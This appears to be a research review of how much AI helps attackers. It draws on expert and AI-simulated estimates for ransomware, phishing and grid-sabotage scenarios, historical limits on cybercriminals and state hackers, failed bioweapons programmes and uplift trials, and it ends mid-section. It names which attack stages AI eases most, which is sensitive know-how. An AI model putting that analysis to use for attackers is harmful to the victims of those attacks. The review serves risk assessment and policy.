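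The experts based these estimates on two published tests of AI hacking skill. Cybench is a set of hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. The experts imagined an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones, then estimated how likely the gang would be to succeed at each tactic with that AI's help. Each expert made 50 sets of estimates for the ransomware model alone.

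For the other eight models, the researchers replaced the experts with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, prompted to play five different specialists, such as a malware analyst and a former intelligence officer. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values. The researchers also ran the simulated experts on the small-company ransomware model to compare them with the nine human experts. The simulated probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but the simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Overall, the human experts expected much larger increases in harm than the simulated ones did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

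The simulated experts may therefore understate the effect of AI, though the human estimates are not a reliable benchmark either. The nine people differed widely about quantities, and one gave a value three times lower than the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account. The table's values with AI come from the simulated experts, whose 90% range for total harm with AI of October 2025 is about $9 million to $1.7 billion a year.

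The "current" AI in these models is now more than a year old. For Cybench, the researchers used the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved about half the tasks. For BountyBench, they had to rely on an older OpenAI model, o3, which found 5 of the flaws. They said this probably made the estimates too low even for October 2025. They also modelled a "saturated" level, at which AI can reliably do everything in the tests.

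### Which tactics gain most

The human experts thought that an AI able to solve the harder BountyBench tasks could make initial access almost certain, because those tasks involve exploiting the kind of flaw that lets an attacker in. For execution, some expected AI to help the weaker OC3 groups most, while others replied that a group must already be fairly skilled to reach OC3. The experts disagreed widely on lateral movement. An AI could help greatly by automating hours of trial and error, but the repeated attempts might also set off alarms.

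The simulated experts were more sceptical about lateral movement. They argued that success depends mainly on how the victim divides its network, and that no amount of skill will connect physically separate machines. This explains why the most likely value rises only from 65% to 70%, then barely changes when the AI gets much better.

To compare tactics across all nine models, Murray and colleagues measured each tactic's contribution as the logarithm of the factor by which AI multiplied its chance of success. On the values in the table, execution accounts for about 40% of the improvement with AI as of October 2025. In their summary, they name execution, impact and initial access as the tactics where AI helps most. In the full results, they add lateral movement and privilege escalation, and stress that the pattern varies by scenario. In some models, the estimated chance of initial access was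 lower with AI.

A shortcut in the method is a reason to treat this finding with caution. To save the experts' time, the researchers did not ask for new estimates of any factor with a baseline of at least 85%. In the small-company ransomware model, this left only five technical tactics that could show an improvement from AI, the same five listed in the full results. A tactic at 85% has little room to improve, so the shortcut has little effect on the estimate of total harm. But the list is not evidence that AI doesn't help with collection or exfiltration, which are missing from it. AI could make both much faster without changing whether they succeed.

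### Results across the nine scenarios

The next table lists the nine scenarios and the direction of the estimates with AI of October 2025.

| Attack | Expected yearly harm | Chance of success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| OC1: phishing to redirect a company's invoice payments | Up (largest rise) | Up |
| OC2: data theft using a bought login | Up | No improvement |
| OC2: phishing for logins to sell | Up | Up |
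| OC3: flooding a company's systems with traffic | Up | Up |
| OC3: ransomware, small company | Up | Up |
| OC3: ransomware, large company | Down | Up |
| OC4: sabotage of a regional electricity utility | Up | Up |
| OC4: sabotage of a multi-state electricity utility | Up | Up |
| OC5: espionage against a defence contractor | Down | No improvement |

Harm went up in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest rise for the least capable attacker. Otherwise, Murray and colleagues found no consistent relation between an attacker's tier and the benefit from AI. No single factor explained the increases. In the scenario with bought logins, attackers made many more attempts, but each was no more likely to succeed. In the small-company ransomware model, going from no AI to saturated AI roughly doubled the number of attempts and, judging by the most likely values, the chance of success.

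The two falls occurred because the simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of the time could mislead skilled attackers or get in their way, and so lowered several estimates a little. In the espionage model they lowered all four main factors, and multiplying the factors compounded the small reductions. In the large-company ransomware model they lowered the estimated size of the ransom, so expected harm could fall even though the attack became more likely to succeed.

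The other cause is that the baselines often included a small chance of a very high value, while the simulated experts tended to answer with a narrow, symmetrical range. For example, a hypothetical baseline with a 90% chance of ten attacks and a 10% chance of a hundred has an average of 19. An expert who thinks AI makes no difference and answers "about ten" has nearly halved that average. The falls are therefore weak evidence that AI hinders anyone, especially since a capable agency can stop using a tool that doesn't help.

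Murray and colleagues also looked for signs that AI would let attackers take on harder targets, and the results were mixed. For ransomware, the estimates suggest that AI would mainly bring groups more victims of the kind they already attack. The estimated number of groups attacking small companies rose, while the number attacking large ones hardly did. Successful attacks increased a lot against small companies and only modestly against large ones.

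In the infrastructure pair, attackers shifted towards the large utility, particularly with saturated AI, but successful attacks rose less there than at the small one. The simulated experts thought that AI of October 2025 could not yet help much with the sophisticated exploits needed for the large utility, but that an AI that solved all the test tasks probably could. If they are right, attackers might become able to attack harder targets successfully quite suddenly. The method is poorly suited to predicting this because it multiplies a baseline, which is zero for an attack that nobody currently attempts.

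### Where the estimates disagree

The estimates differ most on preparing the software. It was the most common bottleneck in the survey by Rodriguez and colleagues, but Murray and colleagues assume in their ransomware model that it always succeeds, and put the gang's hardware and software costs at a few thousand dollars a month. They also cite an estimate that running a ransomware group costs at least $100,000 a month. Software would then be less than a tenth of the budget, and making it free would allow at most 11% more attacks for the same money. This fits well with the NCSC's forecast of minimal uplift in tools for organised crime. The Google experts in the survey were estimating the cost of software that someone had to write, whereas the gang rents most of its software.

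The estimates for the later stages differ for a similar reason. Murray and colleagues list lateral movement, privilege escalation and the search for backups among the most time-consuming parts of a ransomware attack, because people have to do them by hand. In the Google survey, installation and command and control together took less than 10%, and actions on objectives took 11% when SolarWinds was excluded. A gang with rented software has little preparation to do, so work inside the network takes up a larger share of its time.

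Reconnaissance takes 19% of the resources in the Google survey, and the NCSC expected AI to help every group of attackers with it. SaferAI's list of the tactics that AI helps most leaves out reconnaissance because the ransomware model sets its chance of success at 100%, so any help from AI appears in other parts of the model.

The NCSC and SaferAI estimates for lateral movement disagree less than they seem to, because they are for different attackers. The NCSC forecast "no uplift" for novices, who don't know the methods that AI would speed up. The SaferAI model's rise from 65% to 70% is for a professional gang, for which the NCSC also forecast minimal help. Neither estimate covers an AI that can do the whole stage by itself, like the one the novice uses in the earlier example.

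The forecasts for the most capable states point in opposite directions. The NCSC considered these states the best placed to benefit from AI, while the SaferAI espionage model shows a fall. The NCSC's forecast was about states that train AI for their own purposes, and it saw a realistic possibility that some already had enough malware on file to do so. The SaferAI estimates are for an attacker using the best AI with published test results, so they don't cover a state with better models of its own.

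## What limited criminals and states before AI

Research on real attackers can be used to check the experts' estimates. Criminologists have interviewed people who run criminal services and searched millions of posts on hacking forums, security researchers have traced stolen money, and political scientists have reconstructed state operations from forensic reports. Most of this work covers the years before AI could help much, so it gives some idea of what each tier lacked without it.

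### Novices and ready-made tools

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire, England, put up a copy of a gift-voucher website and bought search adverts that placed it above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week. After his arrest, police found 12,000 credit card numbers on his computer, and 197 PayPal accounts in his name had received £323,000. The police and the judge called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton (2022), in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, call it a pretty ordinary cybercrime, unusual only because the police solved it.

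Collier and Clayton sort the criminal world by type of work. New kinds of attack come almost entirely from universities, security companies and states. Below them are skilled intruders, then people who build tools, then "entrepreneurs" who use the tools to make money. At the bottom are beginners, known as script kiddies, who can do little more than follow a guide or use a rented service. The entrepreneurs do most of the direct harm, and technical skill rarely decides whether they succeed.

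Beginners can rent attacks. A "booter", for example, is a website that floods a target with traffic for a fee, and a weak attack costs a few pounds. For *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, Collier, Clayton and colleagues interviewed people who run booters and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat channels. They found that booter customers need no technical skill.

Other crimes required more of the buyer. Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, originally sold for several thousand dollars a copy. The buyer then had to adapt it to each bank and get it onto victims' computers. After someone leaked the source code, sellers began to set up and maintain Zeus for a monthly fee, so customers could pay for skills that earlier buyers had needed themselves. Even then, as Collier and colleagues note, customers had to find an honest seller in communities full of scammers,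 afford the price and cash out afterwards.

A lack of patience also limited criminals. Far more criminal services operate on the ordinary web than on hidden sites, although reaching a hidden site takes only a free program. Collier and Clayton see this as a sign that a small inconvenience easily puts customers off. Suppliers had a similar problem, because most of their work was dull maintenance and customer support. Few competent people would manage a booter's servers, and when one quit, the service could quickly lose its reputation.

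A lack of code therefore probably did not stop most novices. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, found that low-skilled forum users got little out of AI coding tools because ready-made scripts already met their needs. But people on these forums mostly attempt crimes for which tools already exist. Collier and Clayton note that criminal entrepreneurs tend to move into a type of crime once better tools have reduced the skill it requires. If a lack of skill keeps novices from trying harder crimes, it may not show up as failed attempts. Breaking into a particular company and working through its network takes practical experience and tacit knowledge, which a script does not supply.

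### Stolen passwords and money mules

For criminals who wanted to empty bank accounts, keeping the money was harder than stealing the password. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong*, start from an American rule, Regulation E, which limits a consumer's loss from electronic bank fraud to $50, and many banks refund the whole amount. If a password were enough to send money irreversibly and untraceably, any customer could send their savings to a secret account, report a theft and collect a refund. Banks can't afford to allow this, so Florêncio and Herley infer that banks must be able to reverse any transfer that needs only a password, including a thief's.

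Thieves got around this with money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on, often believing they have a real job. In the paper's example, a thief sends $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100 by an irreversible method. When the bank discovers the fraud, it refunds the victim and takes the $9,000 back from the mule. The thief keeps the $8,100, and the mule bears the loss instead of the victim.

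Mules were scarce because most lasted only one transfer. Florêncio and Herley cite one network of infected computers collecting bank logins at a rate of about 300,000 a year, and an estimate by Cisco, the network equipment company, that stolen logins might outnumber available mules by 10,000 to one. A gang with ten single-use mules can empty only ten accounts, whether it has 10,000 passwords or 20,000. The product rule would correctly identify cashing out as the limiting stage, but it would wrongly predict that stealing twice as many passwords doubles the number of successful thefts.

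Stealing small sums to avoid notice would not have helped much. To have an even chance of taking $10,000 in a thousand transfers without being detected, a thief would need the risk of detection to be less than 0.07% per transfer.

Florêncio and Herley also argue from prices. Sellers on criminal markets asked at most about 5% of an account's balance for its login, and in one case asked $500 for logins to accounts holding $10 million. Nobody would sell so cheaply if they could easily empty the accounts themselves. This is weaker evidence than the shortage of mules, because researchers had seen only offers, never a completed sale, and because buyers would also pay very little for logins that were probably fake.

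The argument covers American consumers' accounts, and businesses don't have the same protection. In *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*, jabenninghoff (2012) reports the journalist Brian Krebs's objection that the main victims were small and medium-sized businesses, which had to bear their own losses. But cashing out from business accounts was difficult too. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from organisations, taken from Krebs's reporting, in which criminals took about $5 million and banks blocked or recovered about $4 million of it.

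These limits applied only to attackers who wanted money. Florêncio and Herley write that getting away with money is much harder than destroying things, and that the same hackers might do far more damage if they wanted to.

### What ransomware changed

Ransomware avoids the problem of reversible transfers because the victim authorises the payment and no bank can reverse a Bitcoin transfer. Schneier on Security's *How to Cut Down on Ransomware Attacks Without Banning Bitcoin* compares ransomware with kidnapping, where collecting the ransom has always been the riskiest part because the kidnapper has to name a place or a bank account. Bitcoin gave ransomware gangs a safer way to collect. According to *A Tale of Two Markets* (2022), ransomware that criminals rent as a service grew rapidly after 2019 and earned more per payment than the older, mass-market kind.

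Gangs still had to turn cryptocurrency into money they could spend. In *Plug and Prey*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) studied eight anonymous online markets between 2011 and 2017, when Bitcoin was already in use. Of all the cybercrime services on sale, those for cashing out had the most listings and the largest revenue. In the talk *Dolla Dolla Bill Y'all*, Brown (2016) still called cashing out the hardest part of cybercrime. Bitcoin therefore didn't remove the limit, although both sources predate the ransomware boom and offer little evidence of how hard cashing out was for the large gangs that came later. Those gangs faced a new risk because Bitcoin payments are recorded publicly. *An Anatomy of Crypto-Enabled Cybercrimes* argues that investigators can use this record to track the dominant gangs and shut them down.

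Ransomware also made the gang's income depend on persuading the victim to pay. Some early victims were willing to pay but couldn't work out how to use Bitcoin, so gangs set up help desks for them. Companies with good backups had little reason to pay, so gangs turned to double extortion, in which they also steal files and threaten to publish them. To steal or encrypt the files that matter, a gang has to reach the company's important machines. Ransomware therefore probably shifted the limit for organised criminals away from cashing out and towards the work inside the network, which agrees with Murray and colleagues' list of time-consuming tasks.

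### Buying the missing stages

A ransomware service supplies the encrypting software, a dashboard for following the attack, and storage for stolen files. According to Collier and Clayton, the customer has to deliver the software, set the ransom, collect it and launder it. Some of this work is also for sale, since other groups specialise in initial access. *The Cybercrime Industry* (Lusthaus, 2025) describes a trade made up of coders, entrepreneurs, managers, street criminals and the people who protect them.

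Lusthaus asks how criminals built such an industry when they have so little reason to trust each other. A cheated buyer can't go to court, so some forums hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive and keep records of members' reputations. These forums depend on moderators, who screen posts and handle complaints, often for about $20 a month or nothing.

In *Plug and Prey*, Van Wegberg and colleagues report that the markets sold something for most parts of a criminal business, but that the options for outsourcing were highly restricted and the volume of trade was often modest. They estimate total revenue from cybercrime goods and services at $15 million or more over the whole period, which is small for eight markets. Deals between criminals who already knew each other would not appear in these figures, so a well-connected gang could probably buy more than a newcomer.

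Cybercriminals also struggled to finance growth. The security blog Light Blue Touchpaper compares them to people running a technology start-up with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall. They can't raise money from investors, so they have to pay for new tools out of their profits. Stages that need months of development before they bring in any income are therefore much less attractive to a mid-tier group than stages it can rent by the month.

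### What states need besides a way in

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, but few of them carry out major operations, according to *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought* (Smeets, 2022). In a review of Smeets's book *No shortcuts*, Nakayama (2023) names the United States, Russia, China, Iran and North Korea among the active states. Smeets groups a state's needs into five categories: people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation.

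Smeets considers people the most important part of an operation, and many of them are not hackers. An operation also needs linguists, lawyers, strategists and analysts who understand the target country or organisation. Exploits matter less than people often assume. Smeets quotes Rob Joyce, then head of the hacking unit at America's National Security Agency, who said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into any large network without using unknown flaws. Known flaws also stay useful for a long time. Makers of industrial control systems, for example, take an average of 150 days to fix one.

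Tools are hard to test, because attackers have to predict what their software will encounter inside somebody else's system. Infrastructure includes the servers that run an operation, databases of possible targets, and cyber ranges for rehearsal. Fancy Bear, a Russian group, spent more than $95,000 on infrastructure for targeting people involved in the 2016 American election. That is about 1% of the $10 million budget RAND assumes for an OC4 operation, so the cost of servers was hardly what limited the group.

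Organisation can slow down even a rich and skilled agency. For a 2016 American operation against Islamic State's online activity, lawyers helped work out the plan for notifying others, the mission checklist and the approval process. War on the Rocks, an online national security magazine, argues that US Cyber Command often moved slowly because of a structure it inherited from an intelligence agency, not because it lacked skill or technology.

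Smeets's headings don't show how much time each one takes. *The Subversive Trilemma* comes closer by measuring how long operations took and what they achieved. Maschmeyer argues in it that improving an operation's speed, intensity or control usually worsens the other two. Speed is how quickly an operation goes from start to effect. Intensity combines how badly an attack affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control is how far the attackers command the target system and the consequences. Attackers in a hurry have less time to study the target, so they make mistakes and get caught. More damage requires wider access, which raises the risk of discovery. Tighter control takes longer and usually means fewer targets.

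Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, took five years to develop. According to Smeets, a Dutch agent posed as a mechanic to gather information about the centrifuges, and the attackers used this information to update and install the program. Besides hacking skill, the attack required knowledge of how particular machines in a closed plant behaved. Despite this preparation, Stuxnet spread far beyond the plant, and a Belarusian antivirus company found it.

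### Sabotage in Ukraine

Maschmeyer's main evidence is five operations against Ukraine. Sandworm, a hacking group that researchers attribute to Russian military intelligence, carried out four of them.

| Operation | Time taken | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Staff restored the systems from backups before the vote |
| Power grid, 2015 | 19 months | Power cut of up to six hours for 230,000 people |
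| Power grid, 2016 | 31 months | Power cut of 75 minutes; the attempt at lasting damage failed |
| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Mass destruction of data, measurable harm to Ukraine's economy, and damage beyond the intended targets |
| BadRabbit, 2017 | 12 months | Limited disruption that stayed under control |

The 2015 attack began in May 2014 with emails to staff at energy companies. Within about five months, the hackers had a way into the software that controls the equipment. They spent another fourteen months learning how to operate it. In December 2015 they disconnected about 30 substations, but employees switched to manual control and restored the power.

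Learning took 74% of the operation's calendar time, and removing it would have cut the operation from nineteen months to five. Calendar time is a rough measure of effort, since the group may have been busy elsewhere or waiting for a good moment, but entry was clearly not the longest stage. The companies discovered the intrusion months before the power cut and did nothing, so a victim that responded could have ended the operation while the hackers were still learning.

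The 2016 attack was more ambitious. Smeets cites it as a successful use of known flaws and writes that it cut power to large parts of Ukraine. But Maschmeyer reports that one substation near Kyiv lost power around midnight, and that the part of the software meant to cause lasting damage failed because the hackers had entered the wrong network addresses. A test on the same equipment would probably have revealed the mistake. The hackers had access and an exploit, but they didn't know the target well enough to cause the lasting damage they intended.

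The 31 months that Maschmeyer cites as evidence that more intense attacks take longer include the 19 months before the first power cut. The second attack came only 12 months after the first, as one would expect from a group that had already learned how substations work. This makes the trade-off between intensity and speed look weaker, and knowledge of the target look more important, because a group can reuse that knowledge.

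Sandworm cared less about control with NotPetya than with its two attacks on the grid. It adapted existing malware in six months and caused far more harm than either grid attack had. A state that is willing to hit bystanders therefore faces a lower barrier than one that wants a precise effect. Healey (2022) disputes Maschmeyer's broader conclusion that such trade-offs leave cyber operations with limited strategic use. Whichever of them is right, the grid attacks took a long time to prepare.

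The theory also covers only manipulation, disruption and damage, and the obstacles to sabotage are a poor guide to what limits espionage. A spy who wants to copy files doesn't need to know how to run a substation, and the SolarWinds intruders went undetected for a long time despite having many victims.

### Failures that nobody sees

Most of these cases involve attackers who got in, because a phishing campaign that nobody falls for usually leaves no victim, court case or forensic report. Suppose that 1,000 attempts begin, 900 fail at entry, and 80 of the remaining 100 fail later. A researcher who can study only the 100 intrusions will find that the later stages stopped 80% of attempts and that entry stopped none, when entry actually stopped 90%.

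The state cases are especially prone to this error because agencies don't announce the operations they abandon. The forum studies miss other people. Hughes and colleagues deliberately leave out serious organised crime and states, and anyone who tried hacking once and gave up may never have posted. Florêncio and Herley's evidence is more reliable because they compare the supply of stolen passwords with the supply of mules, rather than relying on a sample of successful frauds.

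Reports of known cases also tend to exaggerate attackers' skill. Victims want to look blameless, police want to explain why a case was hard, and security companies have products to sell. When hackers stole customer data from the British internet provider TalkTalk in 2015, the company called the criminals very smart, but they turned out to be teenagers using a method known since before they were born. Relying on press statements would therefore make expertise look like a much greater barrier to cybercrime than it was.

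### The limit for each tier

The table gives the most likely limits before AI. The entry for novices who attempt a network intrusion is the least certain, because few of their failures leave a record.

| Tier | Stages within reach | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Simple frauds and attacks that somebody had packaged as a tool or service | For packaged attacks, money, patience and finding an honest seller; for intrusions, practical skill inside the network |
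| Mid-tier criminal | Most technical stages, through the group's own skills or by purchase | For bank fraud, cashing out; for ransomware, reaching the machines that give the gang power over the victim, then laundering the payment |
| State actor | Entry to most large networks, given time | For precise sabotage, knowledge of the target's equipment, testing and secrecy; for espionage, probably staff and organisation |

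## What limited biological weapons programmes

Researchers can study far fewer biological attackers than cybercriminals. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Bertherat, Krasny and colleagues, 2024), a collection of essays, cites a count of 23 countries that had or probably had a biological weapons programme since 1915. Outsiders know only a few of these programmes in any detail. In her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University compared the programmes of the United States, the Soviet Union, Iraq, South Africa and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo. South Africa mainly wanted weapons for assassinations, while the other four wanted to kill on a larger scale.

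| Programme | Duration | Resources | Furthest point reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs |
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | Billions of dollars | Weapons based on long-known agents, but none based on engineered ones |
| Iraq | About 20 years | Large state funds, foreign technology | Agents in quantity, but no effective weapon |
| Aum Shinrikyo | 6 years | Millions of dollars | Several attempted releases, with no known human victims |

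Spending explains little of the difference in how much programmes achieved. The Soviet programme began 20 years before the American one, yet by the 1960s the two had achieved similar results.

### A cult with money and scientists

Aum Shinrikyo is the best-documented example in biology of the middle tier, which consists of well-funded groups with a few trained members. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, and its leader, Shoko Asahara, came to believe that it should hasten the apocalypse. It tried biological weapons before it released sarin, a chemical nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway in 1995, the attack for which it is best known.

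*Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), a study led by former US Navy secretary Richard Danzig, reconstructed the cult's programme from interviews and letters with its former leaders. Bleek worked on the early stages of the study and draws on it in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, which concludes that lack of money did not hold the cult back. The cult also had some relevant expertise, as the head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology and another senior member was a doctor. But the work called for practical experience in a neighbouring field, which the head of the programme lacked. At the study's launch, Danzig said that biological work needs a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained person making a chemical weapon can follow a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

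The cult was also badly run. Asahara set its priorities on a whim, and members tended to drop projects that became difficult. Fear of discovery seems to have delayed the cult more than the authorities did. After police arrested three leaders over a fraudulent land purchase in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. It did not resume the biological work until 1992. The police knew nothing about the programme. When neighbours later complained about a smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers took samples but did not have them tested until after the subway attack.

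It is harder to tell which stage stopped Aum. Bleek thinks the group most likely failed at acquisition, but expects that production or release would have stopped it anyway. If a hypothetical group has a one in ten chance of success at each of three stages, its overall chance is one in a thousand, and making one stage certain raises that only to one in a hundred. The idea of a single limiting stage is therefore less useful for Aum than for a ransomware gang that is reasonably good at everything.

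Bleek blames the failure about equally on the cult's bungling and on the difficulty of the task, so a more competent group might get further. Aum kept trying after its failures. Asahara reportedly decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time. The columnist David Ignatius, quoted by CNAS, concluded from the study that the world's dealings with such groups are like Russian roulette.

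### States with staff and materials

Iraq's biological weapons programme was limited less by materials than by missing expertise and political interference. Iraq could buy much of what it needed abroad, sometimes from suppliers who did not know what they were helping with. In her chapter of the 2024 collection, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley describes a programme with equipment for stages that nobody on its staff knew how to carry out. The regime pushed out professional scientists in favour of party loyalists, and political leaders interfered in technical decisions. Iraq also had no specialists for the final stage, turning a biological agent into a weapon, and left it to the chemical weapons programme.

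The Soviet Union had far more scientists. It also had more to hide, because it secretly continued its programme after signing the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, in 1972. The programme kept its facilities and teams apart, so solutions found by one often didn't reach the others. The security service and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility, and some staff faked results. In its last two decades the programme expanded greatly but failed at its main aim of developing weapons based on engineered agents.

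Secrecy cannot explain all of the programmes' difficulties, because the American programme closed in 1969, before possession of biological weapons was banned. It recruited from leading universities, but none of the recruits had worked on biological weapons before, and former staff said that learning to do so took them about 20 years. Low priority and repeated reorganisations also hindered the programme.

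### The 2001 anthrax letters

In 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and members of Congress. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The Justice Department concluded that Bruce Ivins had acted alone, and closed the case in February 2010. Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at a US Army laboratory, according to an official statement quoted by the news blog beSpacific. He died in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the evidence.

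If the finding is right, the attacker had training, material and a workplace before deciding to attack, and did not need to recruit a team or keep one quiet. A trained researcher could have both skill and access, unlike some of RAND's insiders. Such a person would have little to learn from AI and would be limited mainly by willingness and fear of being caught. That fear is reasonable when few people have access. Harvard National Security Journal's *FBI Closes Amerithrax Investigation* (2010) reports that investigators conducted 9,100 interviews and traced every scientist with access to Ivins's supply.

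The letters also show that an attack can kill people without the kind of weapon that states tried to build. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley defines a working weapon as one that can cause mass casualties when delivered, and leaves out localised contamination. So she excludes a 1984 attack in Oregon, in which followers of the religious leader Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh spread salmonella. Her findings about the difficulty of biological weapons are therefore weak evidence about small attacks.

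### Why information was not enough

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's explanation for the failures centres on tacit knowledge. The argument has four steps:

1. Written instructions leave out some of the practical skill that the work needs.
2. People learn the missing part by doing the work, usually alongside others who can already do it.
3. Secrecy and poor management disrupt the teams in which this learning happens.
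4. Information alone is therefore not enough, and even a programme with information, money and materials may fail.

Scientists often adapt a published procedure to their own laboratory without recording the changes, and many can't reproduce each other's experiments even when they have the right training. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, following the sociologist Harry Collins, distinguishes skills that people could describe but usually pass on only in person from skills that nobody can fully describe. An AI model could in principle explain the first kind, if somebody had written them down or the model had worked them out.

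The best evidence that people need to learn from each other comes from a transfer between two Soviet institutes. One had to produce a weapon that the other had designed. Its experienced specialists, including an expert on the disease involved, could not do it from the information they had. The original designers came to train them in person, and success still took five years. *Analyzing Knowledge Production in Soviet Bioweapons Development*, a study of a former production site in Kazakhstan, also concludes that money, recipes and equipment were not enough.

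The third step creates a dilemma for anyone working illegally. Staff learn faster when they can talk freely and see each other's mistakes, but every conversation increases the risk of a leak. An earlier article, *Barriers to bioweapons* (Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, 2012), argued that gathering the right expertise does not guarantee success. Aum, for example, lost practical knowledge when security worries made it move its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji.

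The first two steps are enough to conclude that information alone is insufficient. This conclusion is fairly modest, since it doesn't show how much skill a particular task requires or rule out that an AI able to give good advice would make a difference.

### Objections to the argument

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley explains the five programmes with eight factors, including management style, foreign help and political priority. Because there are more factors than cases, the history cannot show how much each one mattered. Eden, Egert and colleagues (2016) debated this problem in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3*, a set of reviews of the book. One reviewer, Jacques Hymans, suggested that the size of the Soviet programme might have helped its scientists by letting them avoid interference from Moscow. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replied that freedom from interference did not guarantee success, because South Africa's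 programme had plenty of it and its director used the money for personal gain.

Hymans also complained that the book never clearly defines success. An accidental anthrax leak from a Soviet facility in 1979 could have killed far more people than it did, although by the book's account the Soviet anthrax weapon was still unfinished. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley answered that an agent is not a weapon until its makers can deliver it reliably, and conceded that she should not have put her definition in a footnote. Her standard suits an army, which needs predictable effects, but a terrorist group might settle for much less. The states' long struggles therefore probably make the task look harder than it is for some attackers.

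The cases are also old. Much of what is known about the American and Soviet programmes emerged only after 1991, according to a book review from the Arms Control Association. Since then, biologists have automated work they once did by hand, and companies do some of it for customers, which is why governments and companies are interested in screening orders for synthetic DNA. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues, however, that new tools bring new problems, which users need expertise to notice and solve. Even professional scientists call in outside experts when a commercial kit doesn't work. This is a good reason to doubt that a tool can turn a beginner into an expert, but a tool that removes some of the work still reduces the number of specialists a group has to find.

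Brent and McKelvey (2025) make the most direct challenge in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, because much of what makes a technical project succeed can be put into words, which language models can supply. One of their examples is a Norwegian extremist who carried out complicated chemistry to build a bomb. The example shows that a determined person can manage difficult technical work, but it comes from chemistry, where Danzig thought recipes worked better than in biology. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's counterexample is a biologist who says that cells "look happy". The phrase means different things in different experiments, and people learn to recognise the right state by looking.

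Bengio and colleagues report that AI can already convey some kinds of tacit knowledge, while some experts still see equipment, regulated materials and complex procedures as serious barriers for novices. Both views could be right about different tasks. Laboratory experiments with people can test how much practical skill an AI can pass on to a beginner, which can't be determined from history.

### How the obstacles differ from those in cyber

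Some of these obstacles also appear in state cyber operations. The hackers who cut the power in Ukraine in 2015 had to learn to operate the equipment after they got in, and organisational structure slowed American operations. Cyber and biological attacks differ more below the state level, where the comparison is between a criminal gang and a group like Aum.

Criminals can tolerate a high failure rate because they can make many attempts. To use invented figures again, if a gang makes a hundred independent attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success, it is 99% certain to succeed at least once that year. A biological group with the same 5% chance that manages one attempt a year has only a 23% chance of succeeding within five years. Each attempt also uses up materials and gives the police another opportunity to notice.

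Hackers usually find out quickly whether something has worked, because they can run the program and see. Biological work gives slower and less clear feedback, and practice is much less useful when a group can't tell what it did wrong. Even after interviewing the people who ran Aum's programme, researchers could not say for certain why it had failed, so the cult can hardly have known at the time.

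Software is also easy to copy, as the trade in the Zeus malware showed after its code leaked. A biological programme has to handle living material that changes with its surroundings, and a group that obtains another team's instructions still has to learn to use them. Expertise in biological weapons therefore spreads to far fewer attackers than expertise in malware.

Biology also has no known criminal market comparable to the one for ransomware and stolen logins. Aum had to rely on its own members, so an AI that could do the work of a missing specialist might help such a group more than it would help a ransomware gang, which can already hire specialists.

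## Trials of people attempting cyberattacks with AI

Past attacks show what stopped people before AI, but not whether they would have succeeded with it. Researchers can test this by setting two groups the same attack and giving only one group an AI model. They usually use the format of capture the flag, a hacking competition in which players break into deliberately vulnerable systems or programs. Players prove they succeeded by finding a hidden piece of text, called the flag.

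In an early trial by Meta, Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2024, *CYBERSECEVAL 3*) had 31 experts and 31 non-experts from the company spend an hour on hacking challenges with a search engine, then another hour with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as well. The model made no statistically significant difference to their success, and novices benefited only marginally. Because the hour with AI always came second, practice or tiredness could also have affected the results. Success varied so much from person to person that the trial could have detected only a large effect. The model is also now more than two years old.

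### The RAND trial

Between September 2025 and January 2026, RAND ran a larger trial for the AI Security Institute, the British government body that tests advanced AI models. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 people were given challenges in network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges included three complete attack chains of differing difficulty, each with a series of questions. Half the participants, chosen at random, could use AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

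The researchers compared novices with technical participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, according to a follow-up by Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*. Participants had eight hours for the harder challenges. They used the models as chatbots, so the AI could advise them but they had to carry out the attack themselves.

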